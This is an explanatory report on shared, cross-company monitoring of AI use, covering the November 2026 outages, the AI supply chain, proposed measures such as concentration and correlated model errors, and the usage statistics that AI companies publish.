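# Shared Monitoring of AI Use Across Companies and Sectors

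## What shared monitoring of AI use means and who holds the data

Aggregate monitoring of AI means measuring how people across many companies and sectors use AI, how heavily they rely on it and how often it fails them. No single company can do this from its own records. A developer, which trains an AI model and offers it to others, knows about its own models. A cloud provider knows about the machines it rents out. An operator, an organisation such as a bank or hospital that uses a model in its work, knows about its own staff and customers. Shared monitoring is the attempt to combine these records. Most existing arrangements share warnings about attacks or reports of accidents, but little about ordinary use.

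### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer systems failed at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that neither the government nor the companies saw evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures.

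Each owner gave its own cause. Microsoft's email service faltered for most of a day. In its preliminary report, summarised in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), the company blamed a combination of unusually heavy traffic and a hidden defect in a server fix from July. Almost 14 percent of the service's capacity was also out of use at the time because of a separate problem. The FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours after two sites flooded its network with data; at one of them, a contractor had been installing a router. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. The NSA said its classified network went down during routine maintenance, while Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much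 of the web. Both accounts of the NSA failure can be true, which is one reason public statements are hard to compare. Sources even differ on when the Microsoft outage began, with the Associated Press story giving 11 November and Hanson giving 12 November.

People would ask a shared monitor whether failures in such different sectors had a common cause. That cause could be a shared part, such as one cloud region or one make of router, but no shared part appears in the published explanations. It could also be a shared pressure. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI now exposes faster than organisations can absorb the fixes. Clayton's account of the NSA fits that idea. The FAA's trouble doesn't, because it began with work to replace old copper wire with fibre, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft's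 case is harder to classify because the defect dates from July and the company did not specify what the July fix was for.

So the official position that these were separate failures looks right as far as shared parts go, but outsiders can't really test the theory about patching. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". Hanson found that no federal agency had published an account that examined the failures together. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, has had no members since January 2025. Even when it had members, it could not compel evidence, and none of its three completed reviews covered an accidental outage.

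The nearest thing to a shared monitor that week was Downdetector, a website that collects user complaints about apps and services that stop working. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the site logged 6.4 million US complaints in seven days, four times as many as in a typical week. Mark Giles, who directs research at its parent company, thought the timing was mostly a coincidence, and unlike the officials, he had a baseline. Downdetector normally records a little more than one large outage a week (over 50,000 US complaints about one company in a day). That week had four, and two other weeks in the past year had more. A count of complaints can show that a week was unusual, but it can't show what caused the outages.

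AI services had a similar incident two months earlier, on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed in the same morning. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the three companies' incident timelines and found an overlap of 93 minutes. She left out Google's Gemini because the available reports did not give consistent start and recovery times. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, for which it also apologised to its "impacted compute partners". No company has linked the incidents. The timelines don't show whether ChatGPT or Claude relied on the Memphis centre that morning. Businesses that keep a second AI provider as a backup would want to know about any such shared dependency, meaning reliance by many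 organisations on the same model, cloud or supplier, so that one fault can reach them all.

### What one company can watch

Companies already monitor AI in some depth. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers. Automatic filters screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Slower, more careful classifiers then examine the exchanges that the filters flagged, and other programs periodically review the accumulated logs. This monitoring still misses a good deal. The paper cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

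All of this concerns one provider's systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the same scope. It covers whether a given system works as intended, stays available and resists misuse, but excludes measurements of the wider AI ecosystem, such as adoption. Aggregate monitoring starts with these wider measurements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this work "AI ecosystem monitoring" and lists privacy and the infrastructure for sharing insights about use among the key challenges.

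A bigger log at one company would not close the gap, because the missing facts sit with other companies.

### One request from a hospital

Suppose a hospital clerk uses a program the hospital bought from a software vendor to turn a doctor's notes into a discharge letter. The program adds its own instructions and sends the text to a developer's language model, which runs on a cloud provider's machines. The request leaves traces at up to four organisations: the hospital, the vendor, the developer and the cloud provider.

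The hospital knows the most about people. It can record who asked, which patient the letter concerned, whether a doctor corrected it and whether any harm followed. It may not know which model wrote the letter, or that the vendor switched models last week. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, makes the general point to company boards that they don't know what their vendors have done and can learn little from a certificate. The hospital's own records may also be incomplete. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report pointed out that staff who have an approved AI tool may still put some questions to a service on a personal account, which leaves the employer with no log of them.

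*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts data about AI in use by the party that usually has it. It lists the intended purpose of a request and the degree to which the model can use tools such as a web browser under application developers (here, the vendor). The vendor has this data for every hospital that buys its program, so it is the first party in the chain that could notice the same fault at two hospitals. The hospital keeps the data on what happened to the patient afterwards, and rival vendors hold the data from hospitals that use their programs.

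The cloud provider hosts the model and holds aggregate figures on the number of requests, the regions they came from, the customers' industries, and the minutes of downtime each month. The industry figure is less reliable because the host's customer is the vendor, whose account may well be classified as "software" when the work is health care. The text itself also passes through the host's machines, but customers expect privacy there, and Stein and colleagues note that a host might process such data only anonymously, for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

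A developer knows when and how it changed its model, but how much it knows about the model's use depends on who hosts it. OpenAI hosts its own models, so it receives the requests. Mistral, a French developer, has offered its Large model through Microsoft's cloud, and a developer in that position depends on what the host and its customers choose to pass back. Rao and colleagues make a similar point by quoting the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what developers disclose. According to the index, developers do not know how people use their models unless someone further down the supply chain finds out and tells them.

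Suppose the developer updates the model on a Monday, and the new version sometimes drops the last item of a list. A discharge letter from the hospital omits a medicine. At a bank, a different vendor's program uses the same model to summarise complaints, and one summary omits an amount of money. The hospital corrects its letter, the bank complains to its vendor, and the cloud provider's machines run without fault all week. The developer knows what changed on Monday but hears of neither error. Anyone who held the records of the operators, the vendors and the developer could match both errors to the model version and the date. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that signs of an incident are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that no single actor sees them all.

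The chain is shorter when the clerk types the notes straight into ChatGPT. OpenAI is then developer, host and application provider at once, and its records lack only the hospital's information. With open-weight models, anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer seeing the use. If the vendor runs one on rented servers, a cloud provider still holds usage data. If the hospital runs one on its own servers, only the hospital holds the data, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting data at scale from many such small hosts would be difficult.

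No public record lays out the chains themselves, either. Because so much of the network is hidden from systematic public view, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct who supplies whom in AI from news stories, press releases and company blogs. Such a map can show possible chokepoints, but not how many discharge letters pass through them. Adding up the companies' own logs would not give that number either, since the clerk's one request may appear in several of them.

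### Sharing, reporting, response and a fourth flow

Companies that share safety information with others do so for different reasons and under different rules. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of six large AI companies. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often treat as one. The table gives the Forum's comparison, with an added column on usage statistics, which the Forum's scheme does not cover.

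| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response | Usage statistics (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | At regular intervals, whether or not anything went wrong |
| Direction | Many directions | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context | From many record holders to one compiler, then out to users of the figures |
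| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair | Measuring normal use and reliance |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties | Developers, cloud providers, operators, statistical offices |

The Forum wrote about large-scale dangers from the most capable models, but the hospital example can illustrate the differences. If the vendor discovers a trick that makes the model reveal other patients' data, warning its competitors is information sharing, which is usually voluntary and depends on trust. If a patient is seriously harmed and the law requires someone to notify an authority, the notification is incident reporting. If the developer withdraws Monday's update, that is incident response. A monthly count of discharge letters, by model and by region, is a usage statistic.

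The Forum has practical reasons for keeping its three categories separate. Companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. A reporting rule that covers every anomaly will make serious cases hard to find, so the Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It also argues that sharing itself should be narrow in scope, because vague mandates burden participants with information of little value to them.

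That last argument holds for warnings, which somebody has to read and act on, but not for statistics. A million routine requests can be counted without anyone reading each one, and without the count nobody can tell whether ten faulty letters in a month is many or few. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect three kinds of data. Two concern use: how models are integrated into applications, and what people do with those applications. Only the third, on incidents and impacts, resembles what companies send through reporting channels. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data in much the same way and observes that some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have released high-level anonymised usage figures, but that disclosure overall remains limited.

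A body that coordinates these flows can take several forms. A statistical pool collects totals from many companies and publishes aggregates. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest it as a model for AI. In a threat exchange, members tell one another about attacks and weaknesses, as the Forum's members have agreed to do since March 2025. A sector centre, or information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), is a member body through which a single industry exchanges security information. An incident register, such as the AI Incident Database, gathers reports of harm from the press and the public. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that sets rules for its members and can check or discipline them, so it could require them to report counts that they would otherwise share only voluntarily.

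## What a shared monitor would have to measure

Whatever kind of body compiles the figures must first decide what to count and in which units. Measuring five quantities would answer most of the questions that the outages and the hospital example raised.

| Quantity | Definition | Unit | Who holds the data | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use by sector and task | How much work AI does in each industry, and of what kind | Tasks or requests per month; failing that, share of firms | Operators and vendors know the purpose; developers and cloud providers know the volume | Double counting, and wrong labels for industries and tasks |
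| Action without review | Share of AI decisions that take effect before a person has checked them | Decisions, weighted by what is at stake | Mostly operators | Approvals that nobody thought about |
| Shared dependency | How far many organisations rely on the same model, cloud or supplier | Concentration index from 0 to 1; critical services per supplier | Vendors and cloud providers know the links; operators know what is critical | Looking only at vendors and missing what they run on |
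| Harm rate | Harmful events divided by exposure (the amount of use against which one counts them) | Events per million requests or per thousand decisions | Operators and the people harmed know the events; developers and cloud providers know much of the exposure | Changes in how readily people report |
| Misuse across providers | Harmful projects that one person or group spreads over several providers | Distinct offenders or campaigns | Each developer, for its own accounts | Missed links between accounts, and false ones |

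Official work on these measurements is at an early stage. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 200 people in the spring of 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Among other gaps, they report that companies lack trusted standards for monitoring, often don't know which metrics to collect, and have no settled way to pass findings up or down the supply chain.

Financial regulators have made more progress in defining what to measure than in collecting the data. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed indicators for AI adoption and reliance on suppliers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Fewer than half of the members that responded to an FSB survey collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

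### Use by sector and task

The easiest figure to get is the share of firms that use AI at all, which some statistical offices already ask about. This figure doesn't distinguish a bank that drafts one newsletter with AI from a bank that sends every loan application through it. Small firms also dominate such averages, which can hide how large institutions use AI.

The FSB would therefore like inventories of actual uses, broken down by financial activity (such as trading, lending, insurance or payments), by type of AI, and by how much each use matters to the business. Where regulators can't get inventories, it suggests proxies such as patent applications, job postings and spending on technology. These proxies can mislead, and someone who looked only at patents might have concluded that AI adoption had stalled. AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks levelled off in the three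 years before the FSB wrote, yet AI use among US lenders rose sharply in 2025. The two figures do cover different groups of firms.

Pooled company logs would measure how much firms use AI, rather than only whether they use it. Requests are a poor unit, though, because an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) can send hundreds of them to do one job. Finished tasks would be a better unit, but often only the operator or the vendor knows where a task begins and ends. Firms also use labels inconsistently. In reports to regulators, some described a purchased model they had modified as "third-party", while others described the same thing as "internally developed".

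### Action without review

Two hospitals may use the same AI program for equal numbers of discharge letters, but at one a doctor reads every letter and at the other nobody does. A fault in the model will do more damage at the second hospital. So the monitor has to measure the share of AI decisions that take effect unchecked, and it should give more weight to a prescription than to a meeting invitation.

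The FSB proposes two indicators of this kind. One is the degree of automated decision-making at financial institutions, including their use of agents. The other is the autonomy of AI models in trading, lending and asset allocation. Without human intervention, many firms' models could push the market in the same direction. The FSB gives no figures for either indicator.

Operators hold most of this data, since a developer sees approvals only inside its own applications. But a recorded approval doesn't show that anyone thought about it. A doctor who signs 200 letters in ten minutes is recorded as having reviewed them all. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human overseers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. A monitor could also measure how long reviewers spend on each item and how often they change something. But a reviewer who changes nothing may be careless or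 may be reading good letters. An operator could find out which by inserting a few known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### Reliance on the same suppliers

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding up the squares. A single supplier scores 1, and many tiny ones score close to 0. If ten vendors sell discharge-letter programs and each has a tenth of the market, the index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which suggests low concentration. But if eight of those vendors run on one model and two on another, the index at the level of models is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which here is about one and a half, even though hospitals seem to have ten suppliers. If both models run in one cloud, the hospitals all depend on a single cloud supplier.

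This calculation requires knowing which vendor runs on which model, and real figures are less complete than those in the example. The FSB draws on a 2024 survey of UK finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. In that survey, third parties had implemented 33 percent of AI uses, up from 17 percent two years earlier. The top three model providers made up 44 percent of the model providers that firms named, up from 18 percent. For cloud services, the top three made up about three quarters of the total.

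A top-three share limits the index to a range but doesn't determine its exact value. For the model providers, a share of 44 percent is compatible with an index anywhere from about 0.06 (three equal leaders and a long tail) to 0.19 (one dominant provider). It is also a share of names on a form, so a provider that handles a million requests for a bank counts the same as one that handles ten.

Concentration matters less when a service is minor or easy to replace. Firms in the UK survey rated only about 16 percent of third-party uses as highly material. The FSB's indicators try to capture this as well. They include:

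- the number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or on closely connected ones
- the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI
- the cost of switching to another service and the time it takes
- the share of bought-in business software that itself relies on AI

The last item would cover the hospital's situation, where the customer buys a program that includes a model. Switching looks like the weakest area, because the FSB saw little evidence that regulators examine in depth whether firms could replace an AI service.

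### When the backups fail together

A concentration index measures how much depends on one supplier, but not how likely everything is to stop at once. Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate that likelihood. When several parts fail for one shared reason, they call it a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry developed the methods. The industry was concerned about the limits of redundancy, since several backup pumps don't make a plant any safer against a flood that reaches all of them.

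The beta-factor model splits each system's probability of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that all the systems share, and the rest comes from causes of their own. For n systems, the probability that all fail together is roughly

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If five AI services each fail with probability 0.01 in a given period, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If a tenth of each service's failures come from a shared cause that takes down all five at once, the chance is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is ten million times higher. Most of the protection then comes from the first backup. A second service cuts the chance of a total outage from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 900, but a third barely reduces it further, because the shared cause still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking down every service.

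The result depends on the strong assumptions that all the systems have the same p and the same β, that they fail independently apart from the shared cause, and that the shared cause disables all of them. PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a help page for reliability software, points out that the model ignores every combination between a single failure and the loss of the whole group. But a bad update at one AI developer can hit three vendors out of five. PTC's software also offers an alpha model, which gives separate probabilities for exactly two failures, exactly three and so on, but it needs more data.

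The tenth in the example is also an assumption. Estimating it for real AI services would require a list of failures that records how many services each one affected. An operator's own log can't supply this, because it records only that the operator's service went down. This may be the clearest case for pooling records, since even a crude list of outages with times and affected services would be enough.

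### Different models, same mistakes

Outages are at least easy to notice, but in the case of the missing medicine, the model keeps running and writes a wrong letter. The hospital could have another developer's model check every letter, but this helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and the evidence suggests that they often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend for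 accurate models among 130 models, each compared only with models of similar ability from other developers.

Some of this overlap may come from the tests, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a partial check. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

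Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the nine models were equivalent to. For k models with an average error correlation of φ, the formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. Human readers disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. Still, differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between 2.18 and nine, and Kohli's figure for human annotators was 5.79.

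Does it help to pick models from different families? A little, according to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had pairs of open-weight models judge true and false claims, and they counted how often both accepted the same false one. If the two models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

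p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When the team read the models' judgements from their internal activity, choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly. The formula shows why the drop was small. Two models that each err 10 percent of the time are both wrong 4.2 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3 percent at 0.26. Better accuracy can reduce joint failures more. At an error rate of 2 percent, even a correlation of 0.6 gives a joint failure rate of only 1.2 percent. So the finding that stronger models err more alike does not by itself mean they will fail together more often.

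Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often a whole group fails at once. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. The questions might fall into four equally common kinds, one that all three models get wrong and three that only one model gets wrong, a different one each time. All three then fail together on a quarter of questions. But if all three answer one kind correctly and a different pair fails on each of the other kinds, the pairwise figures are the same and the three models never fail together.

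Chen also measured the effect. All 67 models in the test failed on 17 of the 330 maths problems, or 5.2 percent, whereas an estimate from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The count is small (the 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent), and a few wrong answer keys would change the result, but the proof doesn't depend on the count. A monitor that receives only summary error rates from each company, or even comparisons between pairs, can't reconstruct joint failures. It needs records of individual cases, or at least a tally of how many systems failed on each one.

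All of these studies used test questions, and harm in the economy may look different. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, around 20 percent got none. Some of those people may have suited none of the jobs, and in a related simulation, applicants who found work got employers they liked better when all the firms shared a single model. But no firm could tell from its own records how many applicants got no interview anywhere.

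### Why incident counts need a denominator

The number of reports in an incident register is the product of the amount of exposure, the harm per unit of exposure, and the share of harm that anyone reports. The count alone can't show which of these changed. Suppose a register receives 100 reports in one year and 200 in the next. If the share of harm reported stayed the same and people used AI three times as much in the second year, the harm per use fell by a third. If the share reported stayed the same but use halved, the harm per use quadrupled. If use stayed level and journalists found twice the share of cases, the harm per use didn't change.

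*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate changes in exposure from changes in the rate of harm per exposure. It defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which is narrower than total use. For chatbots and self-harm, it counts only conversations in which a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so requests for recipes don't dilute the rate. It then estimates both trends to classify the problem. A problem is escalating if exposure and the rate are both rising, and mitigating if exposure is rising while the rate falls, which may mean safeguards are working. It is concentrating if exposure is shrinking while the rate rises, and receding if neither is growing. The framework leaves a problem unclassified when the plausible range for either exposure or the rate spans more than a factor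 of 100.

Their chatbot example shows how misleading raw counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. That increase surely does not mean chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Nearly all of the range comes from three entries that each summarise many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

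A steady bias does less damage than a shifting one. If a register records one case in fifty every year, its counts can still be compared between years. But participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on press attention, which isn't steady. Rao and colleagues also found that incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people, who may each notice nothing worth reporting.

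If the register includes incidents involving open-weight models but the logs leave out use of those models, the denominator of the incident rate is too small and AI looks more dangerous than it is.

### Misuse spread over several providers

Someone planning a fraud could write the letters with one company's model, build the website with another's, and write the phone scripts with an open-weight model run at home. The two companies would each see only one part of the fraud, which might look harmless, and nobody would see the phone scripts being written.

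The natural unit to count is the offender or the campaign, but developers count accounts. Suppose two developers close 1,000 and 800 accounts for fraud in a month, and each offender has one account per developer. Together they caught between 1,000 and 1,800 people, and only comparing the two lists can narrow that range. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many they missed. If 200 offenders are on both lists, the developer with 800 closures caught a fifth of the people the other caught. If it caught the same share of all offenders, there are about 4,000 in total. This again assumes that the two developers' detections are independent. Clumsy offenders are probably easier for both developers to catch, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

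Existing indicators don't count this way. The FSB suggests tracking the number of AI-related cyberattacks on the financial sector, a count in which one campaign against forty banks could appear forty times. Some companies lack even their own data for the comparison. Rao and colleagues found that few organisations track violations of their terms of service, and that usage logs can't establish what a user intended. Matching accounts also introduces errors. Requiring the same payment card will miss anyone who uses a different card for each account, and accepting the same internet address as a match could link a fraudster to everyone else in the building.

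## What companies and statistical offices already publish about AI use

Companies already publish parts of one of the quantities a shared monitor would need: how much people use AI and for which tasks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft release statistics from their own logs. So does OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests on to hundreds of models from many companies. All four sell the services whose use they measure, and they choose which statistics to release. Statistical offices instead ask firms about their AI use.

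### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Anthropic studies conversations with its model Claude through a system called Clio, in which a model does the reading and researchers work with grouped results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) counts the findings among the most detailed to date on how people use AI. Suppose the hospital clerk from the earlier example pastes a doctor's notes into Claude and asks for a discharge letter. The request becomes a statistic roughly as follows:

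1. Anthropic draws a sample. For *Learning curves*, its report of March 2026, Anthropic (2026) took 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and from its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls the model.
2. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description without names or personal details, such as "drafts a hospital discharge letter". It also answers set questions, for example whether the purpose was work, coursework or personal.
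3. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title. One real title is "Perform corporate financial analysis, valuation, and modeling for specific companies".
4. Anthropic drops groups that are too small, because a small group could identify someone.
5. For the Economic Index, its series of reports on AI and work, a model also matches each conversation to the closest task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor catalogue of what people do in each occupation.
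6. Anthropic publishes the totals, mostly as percentages.

The match to O\*NET shows which occupation usually does a task, but the user may have a different job. For its June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions, so managers apparently use Claude for work other than managing. The match doesn't show the user's industry either, so writing a letter for a hospital and writing one for a bank could be counted as the same clerical task.

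Dropping small groups protects people but makes the results harder to combine. Companies also set different thresholds. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes only figures that cover at least five users from five customer organisations. The secure environment holding the data for OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT released results only for groups of 100 or more, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Suppose 60 users at each of three companies start asking models for help with the same unusual task. With a threshold of 100, each company would drop its group, although the three groups total 180 people. To find them, someone would have to add up the counts before applying the threshold, which takes a method of pooling counts that the companies don't want to show one another.

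### The Economic Index from February 2025 to June 2026

The first edition, in February 2025, classed 57 percent of conversations as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends back requests for changes. In augmentation, the user works through the task with the model, learns from it or asks it to check something. In about 36 percent of occupations, people used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, and coding and writing together made up nearly half of all use. These figures are out of date because Claude was then mostly a chat window, and by mid-2026 many sessions were long tasks that Claude carried out by itself.

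*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, September 2025) added comparisons between places and data on business customers. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), used conversations from November 2025 and introduced measures such as task complexity and whether Claude succeeded at the task. Anthropic uses Claude to produce these ratings, including those of Claude's own success.

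The ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of Claude.ai conversations in the November sample and 19 percent in the next sample, from 5 to 12 February 2026. Anthropic says this is partly because coding had been moving from Claude.ai to the API and newer users were bringing more casual questions. It also reports that coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent. If all other conversations were for work, work's share stayed at 46 percent.

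The March report also puts the share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks done using Claude at 49 percent, compared with 36 percent a year earlier. The newer figure is cumulative. A task counts if it has appeared in any sample so far, so the share can rise even if use stays the same, and it can't fall. Some of the 13-point increase may come from AI spreading to more occupations, but these two figures aren't enough to tell how much.

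The newest edition, from June 2026, replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and a sample from that week alone would have made tax advice look like a much bigger use of AI than it is. Personal use also rises from about 35 percent of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends.

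The same edition rates how much Anthropic's model decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary chats. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation is the closest public measure of the share of AI decisions that take effect without review, but it is a rough one. Anthropic's logs don't show whether a user who types one instruction reads the result before sending it anywhere. OpenAI sorts conversations into asking, doing and expressing. Its 2025 study classed 56 percent of work messages as "doing", meaning the user wanted the model to produce something. Someone who writes an essay with a model, draft by draft, would probably count as "doing" at OpenAI and as augmentation at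 Anthropic, so neither company's figures can be converted into the other's.

### How much of AI use is work

A 2025 study by OpenAI and economists from Duke and Harvard found that work made up 27 percent of ChatGPT use in June 2025, down from 47 percent a year earlier, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. Work's share fell because personal messages grew faster than work messages, which also increased.

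The 27 percent applies to consumer accounts, and OpenAI has kept its consumer and business statistics separate since then. The 26 October release of OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on plans that individuals usually manage themselves. It excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use.

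*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, each measured six months after it signed up. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. More than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text in a given week, and nearly half did technical digital work. These customers are larger than typical firms. Among US public companies, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the rest. The comparison group consists of firms without a matching ChatGPT Enterprise account, and some of them may be heavy users of a competitor's AI, because one supplier's records can't distinguish a rival's customers from companies that don't use AI.

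Microsoft's figure is far higher. Counts and colleagues estimate that work makes up 82 to 89 percent of conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that employers buy with their office software. Their estimate excludes schools, data that must stay in the European Union, and requests made directly inside a document or email. The paper also has an open commercial purpose, as it identifies kinds of work where Copilot is underused and presents them as areas for growth. Of the 238 work activities that the paper attributes to banking, 140 don't appear in Copilot conversations from banks, and these account for an estimated 37 percent of the industry's work. A shared monitor would want the same figure from every supplier.

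Estimates of the share of AI use that is for work range from 27 to 89 percent, and most of the gap seems to come from whether the employer or the user pays for the account. An employee whose company provides Copilot has little reason to plan a holiday with it, and may well use ChatGPT for that after work.

### How much of it is coding

OpenRouter seems better placed than the others because it handles traffic to competing developers' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study OpenRouter wrote with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that programming grew from about 11 percent of the platform's traffic in early 2025 to more than 50 percent by late November. The study measured traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

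The task labels rest on less evidence than the 100 trillion tokens in the paper's title suggest. OpenRouter labels about 0.25 percent of prompts, using a Google text classifier that reads at most the first 1,000 characters. The prompts come only from customers who agree to share data in return for a discount, and a vendor that handles patients' notes would have good reason to refuse. Consistent labels began only in May 2025, which makes the 11 percent figure for programming in "early 2025" hard to interpret, so programming certainly grew, but perhaps not fivefold.

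The table sets the sources side by side.

| Source and access | Period | Unit | Share that is work | Share that is coding or technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversation | About 46% (the remainder after personal use and coursework) | 35% (tasks that belong to computing and mathematical jobs) |
| Anthropic, chat and its office agent Cowork | Spring 2026 | Conversation | Not given as one figure | About a sixth (the output is code or technical work) |
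| OpenAI, consumer ChatGPT | June 2025 | Message | 27% | 10% of work messages ("technical help") |
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT Enterprise | Six months after sign-up | User active in a given week | Not measured | Nearly half of users ("technical digital work") |
| Counts and colleagues, Copilot Chat | February 2026 | One prompt per conversation | 82–89% | 14% ("technical help") |
| Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter | November 2025 | Token | Not reported | Over 50% ("programming") |

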